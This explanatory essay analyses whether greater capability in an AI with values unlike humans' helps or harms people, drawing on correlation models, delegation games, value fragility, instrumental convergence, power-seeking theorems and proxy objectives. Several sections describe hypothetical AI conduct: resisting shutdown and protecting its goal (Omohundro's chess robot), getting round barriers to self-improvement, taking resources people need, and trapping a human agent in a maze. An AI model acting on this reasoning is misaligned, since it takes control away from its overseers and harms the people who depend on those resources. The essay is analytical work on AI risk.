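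| 0.7 | 1.08 | 2.27 | 1.91 | 2.24 |
| 0.9 | 1.39 | 2.92 | 1.94 | 2.82 |

Every agent in the table has non-human values. The strong agent is worse for people than the weak one in the first three rows and better in the last two. The switch happens at a correlation of about 0.58. So even in this simple model, knowing that an agent's values differ from ours isn't enough to tell whether extra capability does harm.

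For any positive r, more search power raises W, because the option the agent picks gets better for people as well as for the agent. More control lowers W whenever that option is worth less than the status quo. With 1,000 options, the agent's pick beats the status quo only if r exceeds 2/3.24, or about 0.62. An agent at r = 0.5 therefore does harm if it gains only control, though it does people some good if it gains only search power.

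In principle, enough search power can make up for a low correlation, but M(n) grows very slowly. An agent at r = 0.5 needs nearly 20,000 options before its pick matches the status quo, and an agent at r = 0.3 needs tens of billions. An agent with unrelated values (r = 0) never matches it, since r·M(n) stays at 0 however large n becomes. This agent does harm without ill will, by replacing something people had arranged to their liking with something random from their point of view.

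How good these results look depends on the baseline. At r = 0.7, the strong agent's pick is worth 2.27 on average, which is better than the status quo but well below the 3.24 that people could expect if the same search used their own ranking. Roughly one time in three, the pick will turn out worse for people than the status quo.

The result also depends on setting the value of the status quo at 2. If it were 0, no better than a random option, any positive correlation would make the agent's pick an improvement, and more control would also help people. People who are badly off therefore have less to lose from an agent that only partly shares their values.

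### What the model leaves out

The agent in the model cannot choose to leave things as they are. So even if it has exactly human values, giving it more control makes people worse off when it sees only ten options, because its pick is worth 1.54 on average. A sensible agent with human values would keep the status quo if none of its ten options was worth more than 2. The result comes from this restriction in the model and is not a counterexample to the only-if claim.

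Search power and control are also separate quantities in the model, but a real agent can use its search power to find plans that give it more control. At r = 0.5, the gain from better search could then come with a larger loss from greater control.

Another simplification is that the correlation is the same across the whole range of options. An option that the agent rates at 1 is worth r to people on average, and one that it rates at 5 is worth 5r. The agent's and people's rankings could agree closely about ordinary outcomes but disagree about the unusual ones that a powerful search finds, which is a standard worry about proxy objectives. More search power could then hurt people even when r is high overall.

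Finally, the agent makes a single choice and uses up no resources. If it fails, the status quo doesn't change. Nobody bargains with it, restrains it or competes with it for land or energy.

### Measuring alignment and capability separately

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives a more general treatment that covers several agents affecting one another. Each human principal delegates entirely to one machine agent, and the agents play a game whose outcome matters to everyone. The paper separates two ways this can go badly. An agent may fail to act in line with its principal's preferences, or the agents may fail to work well together. Either failure can come from what the agents want or from how competent they are, so the paper uses four quantities, each running from 0 to 1.

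| Measure | What it captures | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment (IA) | How similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's | 1 − ½‖û − u‖ |
| Individual capability (IC) | How close an agent comes to its own best response to the others | 1 − ε |
| Collective alignment (CA) | How similar the agents' preferences are to one another | 1 − Σ sᵢ‖μ − uᵢ‖ |
| Collective capability (CC) | How far the agents overcome their conflicting incentives | δ, where agents' welfare is at least w_ε + δ(w* − w₀) |

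In the alignment formulas, u is an agent's utility function and û is its principal's. Comparing them requires putting them on the same scale, because different numbers can represent the same preferences. Someone who rates tea at 1 and coffee at 2 has the same preference as someone who rates them at 10 and 30. Sourbut and colleagues subtract a central value from each function and divide by the size of what remains. The double bars denote the distance between two functions over all outcomes. This distance ranges from 0 for identical preferences, which gives an alignment of 1, to 2 for exactly opposite preferences, which gives an alignment of 0.

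As in Legg and Hutter, the measure of individual capability does not depend on what the agent's goal is. Given what the others do, ε is the fraction of the range between the utilities of an agent's worst and best responses that it fails to obtain. For collective alignment, μ is the average of the agents' normalised utilities and sᵢ is agent i's share of the total strength of preference. For collective capability, w* is the highest average utility the agents could reach together, w₀ is their average utility in the worst Nash equilibrium (where no agent can do better by changing only its own choice), and w_ε is the same figure when the agents make mistakes of size ε.

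The alignment measure can be calculated from the correlation r in the correlation model. Sourbut and colleagues show that, with a suitable distance measure, the distance between two agents' preferences is √(2 − 2r), so individual alignment is 1 − ½√(2 − 2r). Unrelated preferences (r = 0) therefore score 0.29, below the scale's midpoint of 0.5. The break-even correlation of 0.62 corresponds to an alignment of about 0.56, and an alignment of 0.9 requires a correlation of 0.98.

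In the running example, two self-driving cars each take either the autobahn or a road along the beach. Each cell of the payoff table lists the utilities of the first car, the second car, the first passenger and the second passenger, in that order.

| | Second car takes the autobahn | Second car takes the beach road |
|---|---|---|
| **First car takes the autobahn** | Cars 3, 3; passengers 2, 3 | Cars 6, 2; passengers 3, 3 |
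| **First car takes the beach road** | Cars 2, 6; passengers 4, 6 | Cars 0, 0; passengers 3, 0 |

The second car's preferences are close to its passenger's, with an alignment of 5/6 when measured using a simplified distance. The first car's alignment is only 1/3. It likes the autobahn, while its passenger is happiest on the beach road when the other car is not there.

These payoffs give a small example of the harm claim. If each car chose its road by tossing a coin, the passengers would get a total of 6 on average. If both cars pursue their own preferences with full competence, each takes the autobahn, because that is better for it whatever the other car does, and the passengers get a total of 5. If the first car instead has its passenger's preferences and the second keeps its own, two competent cars take different roads and the passengers get 10. Compared with tossing coins, competence therefore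 lowers the passengers' total by 1 when the first car has its own preferences and raises it by 4 when it has its passenger's.

Even with the original preferences, two cars that learned to coordinate on the best joint result for themselves would also take different roads, which gives the passengers either 6 or 10. Learning to coordinate is a different sort of capability gain, and it does not hurt the passengers and may help them a lot, even though the first car's values are still wrong.

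Sourbut and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that the four measures are independent. If any three are held fixed, then for any value from 0 to 1 there is a game in which the fourth takes that value. This is a formal relative of the weak orthogonality thesis. The proof is short because the result reflects how they define their terms, with alignment as a feature of the game and capability as a feature of how the agents play it. The result is therefore not evidence about which combinations of alignment and capability developers will produce.

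### What the theorem and the simulations establish

Theorem 1 concerns the principals' regret, which is the gap between the highest average welfare they could have had, ŵ*, and what they get, ŵ. For N principals, the theorem puts a ceiling on it:

ŵ* − ŵ ≤ (4K/N)·Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + λ·[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R

The first term is the possible loss from misalignment. It is larger when the principals have strong preferences (m̂ᵢ), and the constant K converts a distance between utility functions into the largest possible disagreement about one outcome. The part in square brackets is the possible loss from incompetence, first of the individual agents and then of the group. λ converts the agents' utility scale to the principals'. R accounts for agents giving some principals too much weight, and it can be zero if the scales match or all the agents want the same thing.

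In the formula, capability's only effect is to lower the upper bound on regret, at every level of alignment. This does not mean that more capable agents are always better for their principals, because actual regret can rise even as the bound falls.

An example with one agent and two possible outcomes shows this. Suppose the agent values the outcomes at 1 and −1, and its principal values them at −1 and 1. If the agent is as incompetent as possible, it gets the outcome it likes less, which is the one its principal wants, so regret is 0. The theorem's ceiling on regret is then 6. If the agent is perfectly competent, it gets the outcome it prefers, so regret is 2, while the ceiling falls to 4. The theorem holds in both cases, but actual regret rises because the agent is better at pursuing the wrong outcome. The theorem also measures regret against the best attainable outcome, not against what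 a less capable agent would achieve.

The simulations measure actual welfare. Sourbut and colleagues varied one measure at a time and held the other three at 0.9. At each step they generated 25 random games with about ten outcomes, found the choices that agents of the given capability might make, and averaged the principals' welfare over those choices. Welfare rose with each of the four measures, and alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games. But an individual alignment of 0.9 corresponds to a correlation of 0.98, so the runs that varied capability show that it helps people when agents want almost exactly what people want. This result is compatible with the harm claim.

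An appendix to the paper describes further runs with 10, 100 and 1,000 outcomes, in which the three fixed measures were all set to the same value (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1). Sourbut and colleagues describe welfare's dependence on each measure as robust, but do not separately discuss the effect of capability at low alignment. The design could not have tested the harm claim well, because whenever individual alignment was low, the principals' preferences also conflicted badly with one another.

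At a level of 0, the principals' interests conflict completely, so any gain to one is a loss of the same size to the others. Total welfare is therefore the same whatever the agents do and however capable they are. At 0.25, the correlation between an agent's values and its principal's is about −0.125. This is close to zero, so one would expect capability to make little difference or do slight harm.

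A better test would hold individual alignment low, let the principals broadly agree with one another, and then raise capability. Complete misalignment doesn't require a simulation. If every agent's preferences are exactly opposite to its principal's and the scales match, the principals' average welfare equals a constant minus λ times the agents', so anything that raises the agents' welfare lowers the principals'. The harm claim is therefore true at that extreme in this framework. The only-if claim has a separate problem in the framework, because agents that share their principals' preferences perfectly can still produce bad results together.

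In a further experiment on 100 random games, Sourbut and colleagues found that alignment was much easier to estimate than capability from limited observations. They assumed that an observer can see how much each outcome is worth to the agent and to its principal, but nobody can directly observe either value with a real AI system.

### Whether small differences matter

In the normal model, people lose almost nothing when the agent's values have a correlation of 0.98 with theirs. The option the agent ranks best out of 1,000 is worth 3.18 to them, instead of 3.24 if the values matched exactly. Yudkowsky's thesis that value is fragile contradicts this. He holds that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail, so a goal system could have nearly everything right and still produce a worthless world.

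Yudkowsky argues from examples of minds that lack one component of human values. A mind that had all human values except boredom might find the single best experience and replay it forever. A mind that cared about the feeling of discovery, but not about discovering anything, would arrange to have the feeling constantly. And a mind that valued everything people value except conscious experience might fill the universe with real discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy. Yudkowsky thinks that more than one such omission would be this bad, though not every one.

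*In Praise of Boredom* picks out sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, though it calls making such a list a fool's errand. It says that losing any one of them would lose most of the expected value of the future, but that if an alien species had independently evolved just these few, we might even want to be friends. This implies that an agent could differ from us in many other ways and still be good company, so the thesis is about certain components of human value, not every difference.

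Grace replies that these examples show what happens when a component of human values is missing entirely, and are little evidence about smaller errors. Human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a face. But systems that learn to generate faces from many pictures hardly ever leave out the nose, though a child drawing from memory might. She suspects that the worry made more sense in 2009, when people imagined writing human values down, than it does now that machines learn from examples. She also finds it hard to describe a slight error that would be a disaster, and asks whether it would be an AI with a slightly different concept of justice, or one that valued satisfaction a little too much relative to joy.

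A made-up example shows how both can be right. Suppose a world has ten units of resources to divide between pleasure (x) and variety (y), and its value to humans is x·y. The best division is five units of each, worth 25. An agent that leaves out variety puts all ten units into pleasure, which is worth 0. An agent that cares about both but gives pleasure a weight of 0.6 and variety a weight of 0.4 chooses six and four, worth 24. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it chooses nine and one, worth 9. In this example, leaving out variety loses all the value, a small error in the weights loses 4 per cent, and a large error loses 64 per cent.

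How much an AI's values differ from human values depends largely on which errors training produces. Grace names two sources of error. First, a finite number of examples never specifies exactly what people want, though this error should shrink with more data. Second, training might accidentally create a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended values. Such a system's real goals could be almost anything. Grace thinks the difference may well be very small if developers can avoid the second problem.

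One weakness of the comparison with faces is that a face generator produces typical faces, whereas an agent with a goal looks for the outcome that scores highest. When researchers search without constraints for the image that makes a network respond most strongly, they tend to get noise-like patterns rather than an especially good picture of what the network is detecting. A system might therefore recognise good outcomes about as well as a person does and still choose badly when it picks the one it rates highest from an enormous number.

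There is also no agreed way to measure how close two sets of values are. Leaving boredom out of a list of human values removes only one item, but the resulting world would be hugely different. Two outcomes that seem alike to an AI system may seem very different to people. The measure in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* does not solve this problem, because its users still have to decide how much weight to give each outcome.

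Another objection to Yudkowsky's examples is that a mind without boredom might not last. Animals that have to keep learning, such as parrots and dogs, suffer when nothing changes, while spiders and sea urchins apparently do not. If AI systems had to compete in a changing world, those that never tired of one experience might lose out to more curious ones. This gives some reason to expect certain human-like traits in successful minds. But a system with no serious competitors would not face this pressure, and a system could keep exploring because exploration is useful, without valuing variety for its own sake.

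### Whether other humans share our values

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith (2024) applies the fragility thesis to people and asks, "Who isn't a paperclipper?" The theoretical reasons for expecting slightly different values to produce very different futures apply to anyone, human or machine, who uses great power to push the world as far as it will go in one direction. If a small error in an AI system's values would ruin the resulting future, a small difference between two people's values might do so too.

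Much of what people want is for themselves, their families or their communities, so even two people with similar characters want different things. Perhaps after long reflection everyone would come to agree, or would have enough for themselves and turn to more generous aims. Carlsmith treats this as a claim about human psychology that could be false. The claim would also be convenient for anyone who fears AI systems with slightly wrong values but would trust a human with the same power.

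If small differences in values are catastrophic, a future controlled by almost any other human would also be a catastrophe, and the problem is less about AI than about anyone having so much power. If differences on the human scale are tolerable, so are AI systems whose values differ from ours by no more than that. Grace takes the second view and describes human values as a region rather than a point. A future that depended on an AI system with values inside this region would be no worse, in expectation, than one that depended on another person's values. She also describes a larger region around it, made up of agents that behave acceptably because their circumstances give them a selfish reason to, as many selfish people do. She expects this larger region to shrink as agents become more capable.

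One could avoid the choice by arguing that humans and AI systems differ in kind. People might all have the same components of value and weight them differently, like the agent that chose six units of pleasure and four of variety, while AI systems might lack a component altogether. That would justify fearing AI systems more than other people, but whether it is true depends on what training produces, and the fragility of value does not establish it. It is also not obvious that all people have the same components, since some seem to have no sympathy.

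Everyday life shows that different values do little damage when power is widely spread. The world's population has grown enormously, so each person now shares the planet with billions more people who have different values, and it would be strange to conclude that each is worse off for that reason. Hardly any of those billions has much control over anyone else's life, so p in the correlation model is close to zero for each of them. Their example is weaker evidence of what would happen if one of them could decide the future alone.

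### Good by an impartial standard

Someone might object that the human ranking of outcomes is too narrow a standard. An impartial standard gives the same weight to every being that can be well or badly off, so a future full of flourishing machines could be as good as one full of flourishing people. Even a superintelligence that turned everything into paperclips might create a good world if it was conscious and enjoyed the work. On this view, people should want AI systems that promote impartial value, whether or not they also promote human values.

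A common reply is that impartial value will not appear by itself. Human concern for strangers may have developed because care for relatives, long memories, reputation and gossip made helping others benefit the helper, and the habit then spread to cases where it didn't. A mind with a different history might care about nobody. It might also not be conscious, in which case its success would benefit no one. If so, human values are a better guide to impartial value than values picked at random from all possible values. The reply is weaker against systems that learn from human writing, because their values would hardly be a random sample.

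Whoever is right, a world of happy machines could be just as good impartially and still be worse by the human ranking, which is the ranking relevant to the harm claim. Similarly, a family that loses its house to another family is left homeless, even though an impartial observer may see no loss if the new family enjoys the house exactly as much.

Some humans hold impartial values and count the happiness of machines in favour of a future. Their ranking of futures therefore correlates more closely with the machines' ranking than it would if they cared only about people. But most people also want things that an impartial standard ignores, such as staying alive and seeing their own children grow up. A mother who learned that her children's replacements would be happy might be a little consoled, but would still much prefer to keep her children.

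## Unrelated goals that need the same resources

An agent whose values are unrelated to human values could harm people without wanting to, by taking resources they need, just as a farmer who drains a marsh to grow wheat harms the frogs that live there. In the correlation model, such an agent did harm even without competing with people for anything. Competition could make things worse, because many different goals give an agent a reason to want the land, energy and materials that people depend on.

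### From almost any goal to the same means

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of this argument. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, denies that AI systems with harmless goals will necessarily be harmless. He expects certain "drives" in sufficiently advanced systems of any design. By a drive he means a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, uses the example of a robot that only wants to play chess:

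1. The robot takes the actions that it expects to serve its goal best. It makes no difference whether it runs on neural networks or on hand-written rules.
2. If someone turns the robot off, it will play no more chess, so it has a reason to stop them.
3. If someone changes its goal, it will probably play less chess in future, so it has a reason to protect the goal.
4. Better software would improve every later game, so it has a reason to improve itself and to get round any barrier that prevents this.
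5. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more space, time, energy and matter, so it has a reason to acquire them. A goal that is only about chess gives it no reason to care who gets hurt.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis extends this reasoning from chess to a wide range of final goals and situations. Capability matters to the argument because Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be better at recognising these instrumental reasons. A simple chess program would also play less chess if someone unplugged it, but it has no information about its power supply.

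These reasons can fail in particular cases. Omohundro mentions that an agent might add revenge to its goals, because being known to seek revenge deters attackers. An agent with good advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own. A sea squirt larva digests part of its brain after attaching itself to a rock for life.

The first step is also open to question. Omohundro argues that an advanced system would remove its own inconsistencies until it acted as if it maximised a utility function. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could waste all her money travelling in circles, and a system that noticed such a flaw in itself would want to fix it. The philosopher Christian Tarsney is sceptical of such arguments, although he assumes a utility maximiser in his own work on power.

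These reasons lead to harm only if the agent can get its way and people lose when it does. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) distinguishes three ways a superhuman agent's search for power could be catastrophic. First, people could lose control of their future, which might itself be terrible for them. Second, the agent might use its power for a final goal that is terrible for people, such as turning the solar system into paperclips. Third, it might kill or enslave people on the way to its goal so that they could never threaten it.

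### A region the agent does not care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses a model of a universe divided into regions to test whether an agent with no interest in people would leave them alone. The agent spends resources to act in each region, and some actions produce more resources. Its utility is the sum of what it gets from the final state of each region, and it always finds the best strategy available. It is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes its utility.

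The simplest example in "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" is the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose that its own region is 0000, that people live in a region they have arranged as 0110, and that it starts with no energy. If it leaves the human region alone, it can get at most two 1s, by burning two of its own bits and flipping the other two. If it burns all four human bits, it can turn its own region into 1111. It therefore destroys the human region, although it has no preference about what happens there.

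Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a general version of this result. Suppose taking resources from a region yields at least as much as it uses up, and the agent can use those resources to do better elsewhere than it otherwise could. Then every optimal strategy interferes with that region. This holds even if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could possibly lose there.

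Caring about the region may not protect it either. If the agent also wanted 1s in the human region, it would set some of the bits there to 1 and burn nearly all the rest. People who wanted 0110 would lose their arrangement whether the agent wanted 1s there or was indifferent to the region. An agent would protect their arrangement if it cared about the same features of the region as they do.

Some critics reply that space contains so much energy and matter that a powerful AI would have no reason to take the Earth's resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that an agent that wants as much as possible will take the Earth's resources as well, unless doing so uses more resources than it gains. They estimate that a square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day and holds about a hundred million joules in plants and other living matter. The agent might trade with people,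 but in their model it does so only while it gains more from trade than from force.

The model assumes an agent that never overlooks a good plan, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that they cannot use it to tell when a more limited agent would start to behave like this. The result also depends on how much the agent has left to do. If its own region were 1110, it would need only one unit of energy, so it would have no reason to burn more than one human bit, though it would be indifferent to the other three.

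### A contest for one unit of resources

A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows which features of a goal matter. People and an AI compete for one unit of land. Both make the same effort, and each side's share is proportional to how effective it is. If the AI is k times as effective, people keep 1/(1 + k) of the land. If the AI wants only 0.1 units, it stops once it has that much.

| How effective the AI is (k) | People keep, if the AI wants all it can get | People keep, if the AI wants only 0.1 |
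|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.9 |

Neither AI has human values, but the effect of greater capability on people depends heavily on whether the AI's goal can be satisfied. The harm claim is true of the first AI, since each gain in capability leaves people with less. The second AI can get its 0.1 units once it is a ninth as effective as people, and any further gain in capability takes nothing more from them.

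An agent with a modest goal may still take extra resources to make success more certain. Suppose 0.1 units of land give the AI a 99 per cent chance of success, and another 0.5 units, used for guards and spare parts, would raise this to 99.9 per cent. An AI that maximises its chance of success will take the extra land. The AI will leave that land alone only if it is willing to settle for a good enough chance. Even this may not be safe. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that an agent looking for any good enough plan might choose to build a second, more ambitious agent.

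The goal's time horizon matters too. Suppose the two sides compete for a new harvest of one unit every year for ten years, with k at 99. If the AI's goal never expires, people get 0.1 units over the decade. If it expires after the first year, they get 9.01. This assumes the land recovers, which it won't if the AI ruins the soil for a single harvest.

A third feature is reach, or how much of the world the agent can use. If the AI can use only a fifth of the land, people keep the other four-fifths and a share of the contested part, for a total of 0.802 units when k is 99. An agent whose goal concerns only a small place can still have a wide reach, because resources from elsewhere may help it achieve that goal. The agent in the Bit Universe, for example, cares only about its own region but still burns the bits in the other one. Reach can also grow with capability if the AI invents a way to use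 land that was useless to it before.

Finally, goals differ in how many resources they need. An AI that wants to print a fixed number of books might need 0.4 units of land at first and 0.2 after it becomes twice as efficient. People would then keep 0.8 units instead of 0.6, so this gain in capability would help them even though the AI's values are unrelated to theirs. If the AI wanted as many books as possible, it would use the saved land to print more.

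The example also assumes a fixed amount of land. If a more effective AI could create more of what people need, people might do well with a small share. But when k is 99, the total would have to grow fiftyfold for people to have as much as they did when k was 1, and a hundredfold for them to have as much as they did without the AI.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask whether seeking power is optimal for most goals. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They use Markov decision processes, in which an agent's actions move it between a finite number of states, possibly with some randomness. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the agent gives to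 later rewards, and is near 1 for a patient agent.

The power of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a randomly drawn reward function and E is the average over all such draws. V\* is the most reward the agent can expect if it starts in s and acts perfectly. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent cannot control it. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

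Suppose that each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. A robot that is permanently off has only one state available, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random reward. A robot that can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two random rewards. If it could go straight to any of ten states and stay there, its power would be 10/11, or about 0.91.

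The theorem's central idea is to count goals. In a simplified example, a patient robot cares only about where it ends up. If it lets someone shut it down, it ends in the "off" state, and if it stays on, it can choose among three other end states. If any four different rewards are assigned to these four states in every possible order, "off" gets the highest reward in a quarter of the orders, so staying on is best in the other three-quarters. With 99 alternatives to "off", staying on is best in 99 per cent of the orders.

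Turner and colleagues prove that most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open in any environment with a certain symmetry. Roughly, the options after one action must include a copy of the options after another, with different states arranged in the same pattern. Many environments in which an agent can be shut down or destroyed have this symmetry.

The theorem applies to optimal agents, and Turner and colleagues leave extending it to learning systems for future work. It also counts reward functions regardless of which ones developers would choose or training would produce. If we knew that a robot wanted only to be off, "off" would be the state that gave it the most power by this definition. The theorem compares different actions by an optimal agent, not a strong agent with a weak one, so it does not directly test whether a more capable agent makes outcomes worse for humans.

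It also does not establish that one agent's power comes at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that all of them would accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested. Each has complete power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. He thinks that one agent's power must come at least partly at another's expense when agents want different things and will not defer to one another.

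### Two agents in a maze

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, studied this kind of rivalry in simulations where two agents, representing a human and a powerful AI, move around a grid. The human first learns the best way to behave for each of many randomly chosen reward functions, while the AI moves at random. The human's behaviour is then fixed, and the AI learns the best way to pursue its own reward function in response. This is meant to represent an AI that learns so much faster than people that their behaviour barely changes while it learns.

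They adapted Turner and colleagues' measure of power to two agents. Each agent's power in a given situation is the future reward it can expect from there, averaged over many pairs of reward functions. They then calculated the correlation between the two agents' power across all situations. The correlation is negative if one agent tends to have less power in situations where the other has more.

When a human and an AI with unrelated goals shared a grid of nine cells, the correlation between their power was about −0.5. Harris and simonsdsuo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default". The human had the most power when it was in the centre and the AI was in a corner, where the AI had fewer places to go.

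They found the same pattern in a maze of 31 cells. In one example with short-sighted agents, the human's power was 0.680 when the AI stood in a corridor and 0.653 when it stood at a junction, where it had more moves. In a second version, the agents could not share a cell, so one could block the other's path. The table gives the correlation between the human's power and the AI's power in each version.

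| | Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Agents cannot share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

Blocking gave short-sighted agents a shared interest but put far-sighted agents in conflict. Short-sighted agents both lost power when they stood next to each other, so both had a reason to keep apart. A far-sighted AI had the most power when the human was in a dead-end corridor and the AI was close enough to trap them there. Signs of this appeared rather suddenly when γ rose above about 0.9. The AI's goals had nothing to do with the human's, but it still gained from being able to take away the human's options. When blocking was impossible, however, far-sighted agents were less at odds than short-sighted ones, so a longer time horizon does not always increase conflict.

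The conflict shrank as the agents' goals became more alike. On the nine-cell grid, the experimenters gave the agents identical rewards some of the time and unrelated rewards the rest of the time. The correlation between the agents' power rose from −0.5 to zero when the correlation between their goals reached about 0.2, and to 1 when their goals were identical. The 0.2 figure depends on this way of mixing goals. With identical goals, the human had slightly more power when the AI was in the centre and the human was in a corner (0.921) than the other way round (0.914), so the human gained more from the AI's freedom of movement than from its own.

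Some of the conflict comes from how the experiments work. Rewards depend on where both agents are, so whenever the AI moves, the human faces a new set of rewards. The human also cannot learn to deal with the trained AI, though a real person would try to. Harris and simonsdsuo say they based their conclusions on anecdotal examples, not a systematic study. They did not report whether the human did worse with a more capable AI than with a less capable one, which is what the harm claim is about. The experiments do show that two agents with unrelated goals can get in each other's way.

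### How much the argument predicts

The theorem and the experiments both use randomly chosen goals, and critics doubt how much they imply about AI systems that people build. According to Tarsney, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the power-seeking theorems do not show what they are supposed to and do not strongly support fears of catastrophe. Tarsney points out that the theorems make fairly specific assumptions, such as an agent that adds up rewards over time or a universe divided into regions. One reply is that even a narrow theorem can rebut the charge that people who worry about power-seeking are attributing human instincts to machines, because the agents in Turner and colleagues' theorem have no instincts.

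In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to find that an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to leave less to chance and to preserve its desires. But he does not think its choices are more likely than not to promote its survival or gain it resources. One reply is that resources are useful for what an agent can do with them later, so a model of a single choice cannot test their value.

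Gallow also warns against making the thesis true by definition. If "power" just means the ability to get what you want without giving anything up, it is obviously useful, but that doesn't show that land, money or control over people is useful. Turner and colleagues' definition is open to a similar complaint. They show that having more options is useful for many goals, but someone who predicts that an AI will seize farmland still has to show that farmland would give that AI better options.

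*Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?* (2025) raises a different objection. It argues that predictions about the kinds of power artificial general intelligences (AGIs) will seek usually assume that AGIs will understand the world much as humans do. Without this assumption, it is unclear whether they would seek any familiar kind of power. A mouse, for example, has no concept of money and may use a banknote to line its nest. But the paper accepts that AGIs might also discover kinds of power that nobody has thought of, which could be dangerous in ways people have not prepared for. So the objection makes the danger harder to predict, but not clearly smaller. It also seems less convincing for basic needs. A computer cannot run without electricity, however it represents electricity, and a system that plans well would have to account for this in some form.

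Tarsney tries to make the thesis precise and general. He defines power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility and has a random utility function, so every outcome is equally likely to be the one it prefers. The agent's probability of choosing the more powerful of two positions depends on what "more powerful" means.

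| The stronger position offers | The random agent will choose it |
|---|---|
| Everything the weaker one does, and more | More often than not |
| Everything the weaker one does, and more in every direction | Almost certainly |
| A larger set of the same pattern, perhaps with different outcomes | At least as often as not |
| A set of the same pattern that is larger in every direction, perhaps with different outcomes | More often than not |

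Survival is a good example of the first kind of power, because a surviving agent can either do nothing, as a destroyed agent must, or do something else. But real choices usually open some options and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose.

In the ten-outcome case of his proof, an agent chooses between two positions. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it give any one outcome a 25 per cent chance, leaving each of the others with about 8 per cent. An agent that hates one outcome and is equally happy with the rest prefers the first position, because it can rule that outcome out. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25 per cent chance of success instead of 11 per cent. We therefore need to know something about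 an agent's goals to predict which position it will choose.

The thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome it likes. Tarsney argues that most utility maximisers would want this power unless their prospects were already very good or seeking it had very large downsides. The AI that needs only 0.1 units of land, and is almost sure to get them, falls under the first exception. The thesis may predict little in a world with many strong parties, where seeking power is risky and can make an agent lose other things it wants.

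The argument therefore supports the harm claim better for the most capable agents than for less capable ones. An agent that can't realistically dominate everyone else may have good reason to leave people alone, and may lose that reason as it becomes more capable. Tarsney adds that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. But he does not claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. Their developers might manage to give them an aversion to power, or values close enough to human ones that any power they gained would do no harm.

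## Objectives that are nearly right

The power-seeking theorems assume goals drawn at random, but developers choose the goals they give a system. What they want is often hard to measure, so they use a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for the real one. A school that wants educated pupils might reward its teachers for exam results. At first the teachers prepare their lessons better and the pupils learn more. If the reward is large and the teachers are good at earning it, they may eventually drop music and spend the year on past papers. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

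An agent with a proxy objective has values that partly overlap with human ones. Making it more capable might therefore help people up to a point and harm them beyond it.

### Attributes that nobody measures

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who can change the world only through a robot. The person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. The robot's objective is a proxy that covers only some of the attributes. The robot increases this proxy step by step, eventually reaching the highest value the resources allow.

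Their example is a service that recommends posts and videos. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. Raising an attribute by one therefore uses more attention the higher it already is. Going from 2 to 3 uses 5 units, and going from 8 to 9 uses 17. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than well-being, so the designers tell the robot to maximise the sum of those two.

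The table adds two assumptions to the example, a starting point and a rule that no attribute can fall below zero.

| State | Ad revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| Peak on the most direct route | 4.4 | 5.9 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 10.3 | 19.4 |
| Best state for people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

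In the model, the robot can pass through the best state, because the proxy would rise from 6 to 10 and then to 14.1. But to do so it would have to raise diversity from 4 to 5, which doesn't increase the proxy. If it raises the proxy by the most direct route, true utility peaks at 19.4. Either way, the proxy ends at 14.1 and nothing is left of the two unmeasured attributes.

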